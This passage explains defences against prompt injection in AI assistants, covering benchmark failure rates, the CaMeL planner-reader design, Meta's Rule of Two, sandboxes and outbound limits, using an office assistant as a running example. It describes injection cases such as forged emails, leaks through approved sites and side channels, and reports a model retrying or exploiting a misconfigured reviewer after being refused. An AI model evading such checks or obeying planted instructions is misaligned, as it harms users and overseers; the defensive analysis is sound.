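Gray Swan has made a benchmark out of attacks from its contests, and AI companies report results on it in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, used a version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and the operation of graphical programs, according to TechFeed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results:

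| Model | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

In September, OpenAI reported a failure rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0% on the same version of the benchmark, which had 1,810 attacks. Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's card, which used a different version, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%.

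The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting in which the model works. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Another VentureBeat article reports that, for the later Opus 4.8, a single attempt by an adaptive attack program worked 7.03% of the time in coding without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The two coding tests may have used attacks of different strength, so Opus 4.8 isn't necessarily more vulnerable in coding than Opus 4.6.

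More attempts help an attacker, though by less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. Attacks apparently almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An average doesn't show which kind of scenario a firm's own assistant resembles.

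The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most impressive result so far. In Anthropic's own browser software, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. These probably used the same 129 websites on which professional attackers had tested Opus 4.8. The result is good, but "solved" is too strong, because Wilson's formula puts the upper limit on the attacks' true success rate at 2.9%.

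The companies ran or commissioned all of these tests for their own system cards. In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing results from tests it pays for itself. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps the benchmark questions private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's injection results for 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The protection therefore depends heavily on which model a firm's supplier has chosen, which Joan may not know.

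Gray Swan works with several of the companies it rates, so it isn't fully independent. Its benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks. They are strong because people devised them against capable models, but nobody tailors them to the model under test. An attacker who did would probably exceed the tracker's 2.3%, though nobody knows by how much. PromptArmor, a company that assesses the risks of AI products, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successful attacks on every provider's leading models, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warns that attackers have moved on to long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), so new attacks should keep coming.

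### CaMeL

The defences discussed so far try to keep the model from being deceived. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts what a deceived model can do. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and the design borrows from the capabilities Hardy recommended for the Tymshare compiler. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes its main parts: two language models with different jobs, labels attached to data, and a policy check before every tool call.

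Suppose Joan makes her usual Tuesday request, "Summarise today's mail and arrange the meeting the client asked for." Her inbox now also contains the email in which the fake subcontractor asks for the Fenwick survey to be sent to a private address.

The first model, the planner, sees Joan's sentence and the list of tools but none of the mail. It writes the whole task as a short program, roughly like this:

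```
mail    = read_mail(today)
summary = ask_reader("summarise", mail)
details = ask_reader("find day, place and guests", mail)
week    = read_calendar()
slot    = first_free_hour(week, details.day)
create_meeting(slot, details.place, details.guests)
```

The second model, the reader, receives the mail when the program runs. It has no tools, and it must answer in a fixed form, such as a date, a place and a list of addresses. The subcontractor's email may well cause it to give a wrong answer. But the program has no step that opens the survey or sends mail, and the reader can't add one. This attack fails because only the user's request can determine the program's steps.

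Now suppose Joan asks the assistant to send Oduya the survey at the address in his latest email, and an attacker has written an email that poses as his. The plan has to include `send_mail` this time, so the first rule no longer helps. The labels do. Each piece of data carries a record of where it came from and who may see it. When the program combines two pieces a and b into a new piece v, the usual rule in such systems is

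sources(v) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)
readers(v) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

When the program combines two pieces of data, the new piece keeps all the sources of both and may go only to people allowed to see both. The attacker's address therefore keeps the label "from an outside email" however often the program copies or reformats it. Before `send_mail` runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a written policy for that tool. Because the recipient's address came from a stranger's message, the code refuses or asks Joan.

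### What CaMeL costs, and what it misses

According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default refuses any tool call whose inputs contain untrusted data, directly or indirectly. That would also block Joan's ordinary meeting, since the place and the guests come from Oduya's email. The firm would have to write a policy that allows the meeting, perhaps after Joan has checked the guest list.

The plan also has no step for looking up opening hours, because the planner hadn't read the email that linked to them. The assistant might book the site office for half past four, when it is shut. In the original run, the assistant found the link as it worked and followed it. Being able to change course like this helps Joan, but an attacker can also exploit it.

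Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL, with its strict default, completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. An unprotected agent fails some tasks too, so the defence is responsible for somewhat less than the remaining 33%. Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to treating all outside data as equally risky. They also point out that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. They estimate from GPT-4's speed that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which becomes hard in a company with hundreds of tools.

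Several attacks remain possible. The subcontractor's email can lead the reader to write a false summary, for instance one that gives a new bank account for Fenwick Homes. The summary involves no tool call, so no policy applies, and Joan may send the payment there herself. An email can also supply a wrong date in the correct form. And if Joan pastes a stranger's text into her own request, the planner treats it as hers.

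Data can also leak through side channels, which means through how the program behaves rather than what it sends. If a plan fetches a supplier's page once for every unpaid invoice, the supplier can learn the number of unpaid invoices by counting the visits. An error that occurs only when a secret condition is true reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question. Fourteen such answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, because they can distinguish 16,384 (2¹⁴) possibilities and there are only 10,000 PINs.

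Tallam and Miller propose several improvements, including sorting actions by risk. Reading the calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and sending anything outside the firm would need full checks and approval. On Tuesday, Joan would have to approve only the invitation. They also propose capping loops that depend on secret data and scanning the assistant's answers for planted instructions. The scan is another filter, with the same weaknesses as the ones Nasr and colleagues defeated. In Tallam and Miller's own tests, reusing plans for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary code cut delays by up to half. However, they haven't published a test of the complete design, and the figure they cite for risk tiers (over 90% of legitimate work preserved) comes from conventional access control.

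Microsoft's FIDES system also tracks where data comes from and where it may go, and it uses fixed rules to block indirect injection, PYMNTS reports. A fixed rule always gives the same decision for the same labels, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording a message.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler limit that a firm can apply without building a new system. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

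- A: it processes text that an outsider could have written.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, normally with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but C includes making changes as well as communicating, so the rule also covers an agent that an attacker could manipulate into deleting a file.

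Tarn Lane's assistant has all three. The firm could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but then it would miss new clients, and a criminal who had taken over Oduya's mailbox could still reach the assistant. Removing B would stop the assistant from reading Joan's calendar. Restricting C is probably the best choice. The assistant could write to people the firm already deals with, and Joan would have to approve anything addressed to someone new.

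An agent can also change its properties partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent first researches on the web without any private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Meta notes that the rule can fail when the user approves a warning without reading it. It can also fail when someone misjudges what an agent can access. Cline's bug-report agent had A and C but seemed to lack B, until the shared cache gave an attacker a way to the publishing credentials.

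### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system controls what files, programs and connections a process can use. If an attacker gets an assistant to run malicious code, the code can damage only what the sandbox lets it reach. Sandboxes work well against this, but Tallam and Miller point out that they don't address misuse of permitted functions. If the sandbox lets the assistant send mail, a planted instruction can still get it to send private data in a plausible-looking message.

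Most useful agents also need to act outside the sandbox. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI tested how agents respond when this reviewer refuses a request. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal. These tests involved no attacker, so a sandbox may have to withstand an agent that simply keeps trying after a refusal.

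A limit on outgoing traffic restricts the agent to approved addresses. It would have stopped the attack on Grok if the attacker's site wasn't approved. For agents that browse widely, Meta suggests allowing addresses that a trusted source has returned, but not addresses that the agent has constructed itself.

Restrictions on which sites an assistant can contact have failed in practice. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list of approved sites by using a Teams service on the list, and Ayush Paul's single-letter links got past Claude's limits on which addresses it could visit. In each case the vendor could close the gap once someone had found it. An approved list also makes an assistant less useful, because the site a new client links to won't be on it.

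### Hardening or limits?

Some developers now think that hardening, which means steadily improving the model and its filters, makes the remaining risk small enough to accept. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says that Opus 5's training, combined with injection detectors and an automatic safety mode in its coding tool, brings successful attacks down to "~0". The trend supports him, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each cut their failure rate by more than half from one model to the next on the same test. Hardening also leaves the assistant free to do what the firm bought it for, such as looking up opening hours and inviting the architect.

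Others trust only limits outside the model. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, welcomed Meta's rule as a sign that "hard boundaries" were becoming popular, and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said prompt injection could be fixed. Meta itself leaves open the possibility of a fix, presenting the rule as necessary until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

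The case for limiting an assistant's permissions is stronger where a successful attack would do serious harm. A firm can check its settings to confirm that the assistant has no permission to pay invoices, but it can't inspect a model to confirm that no email attack will succeed. It has to rely on tests, and as those 12 defences showed, a low failure rate can be misleading when the test uses a fixed set of attacks. A supplier may also replace the model with a weaker one, but the assistant's permissions would stay the same.

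Limits have failed too. EchoLeak, the letter-by-letter leak from Claude and the Cline theft all got past restrictions that someone had thought sufficient. A limit reliably blocks only the exact thing it forbids, and people tend to overlook a route around it. Hardening helps because fewer attacks get far enough to exploit such a route. It is also the main technical protection against false summaries and wrong dates, which no permission check catches.

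Even the companies that report the most progress in hardening don't advise customers to rely on it alone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. It tells security teams to check whom the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

For Tarn Lane, a failure rate of 2% within 15 attempts may be tolerable if the worst result is a meeting at the wrong time, which Joan can move, but not if client files are at risk, because an attacker can keep trying and the firm can't recover a file once it's sent. The firm could let a well-tested model read and summarise freely, and use a fixed rule to block files from going to new addresses without Joan's approval. She would still have to ring Fenwick Homes if a summary mentioned a change of bank details.
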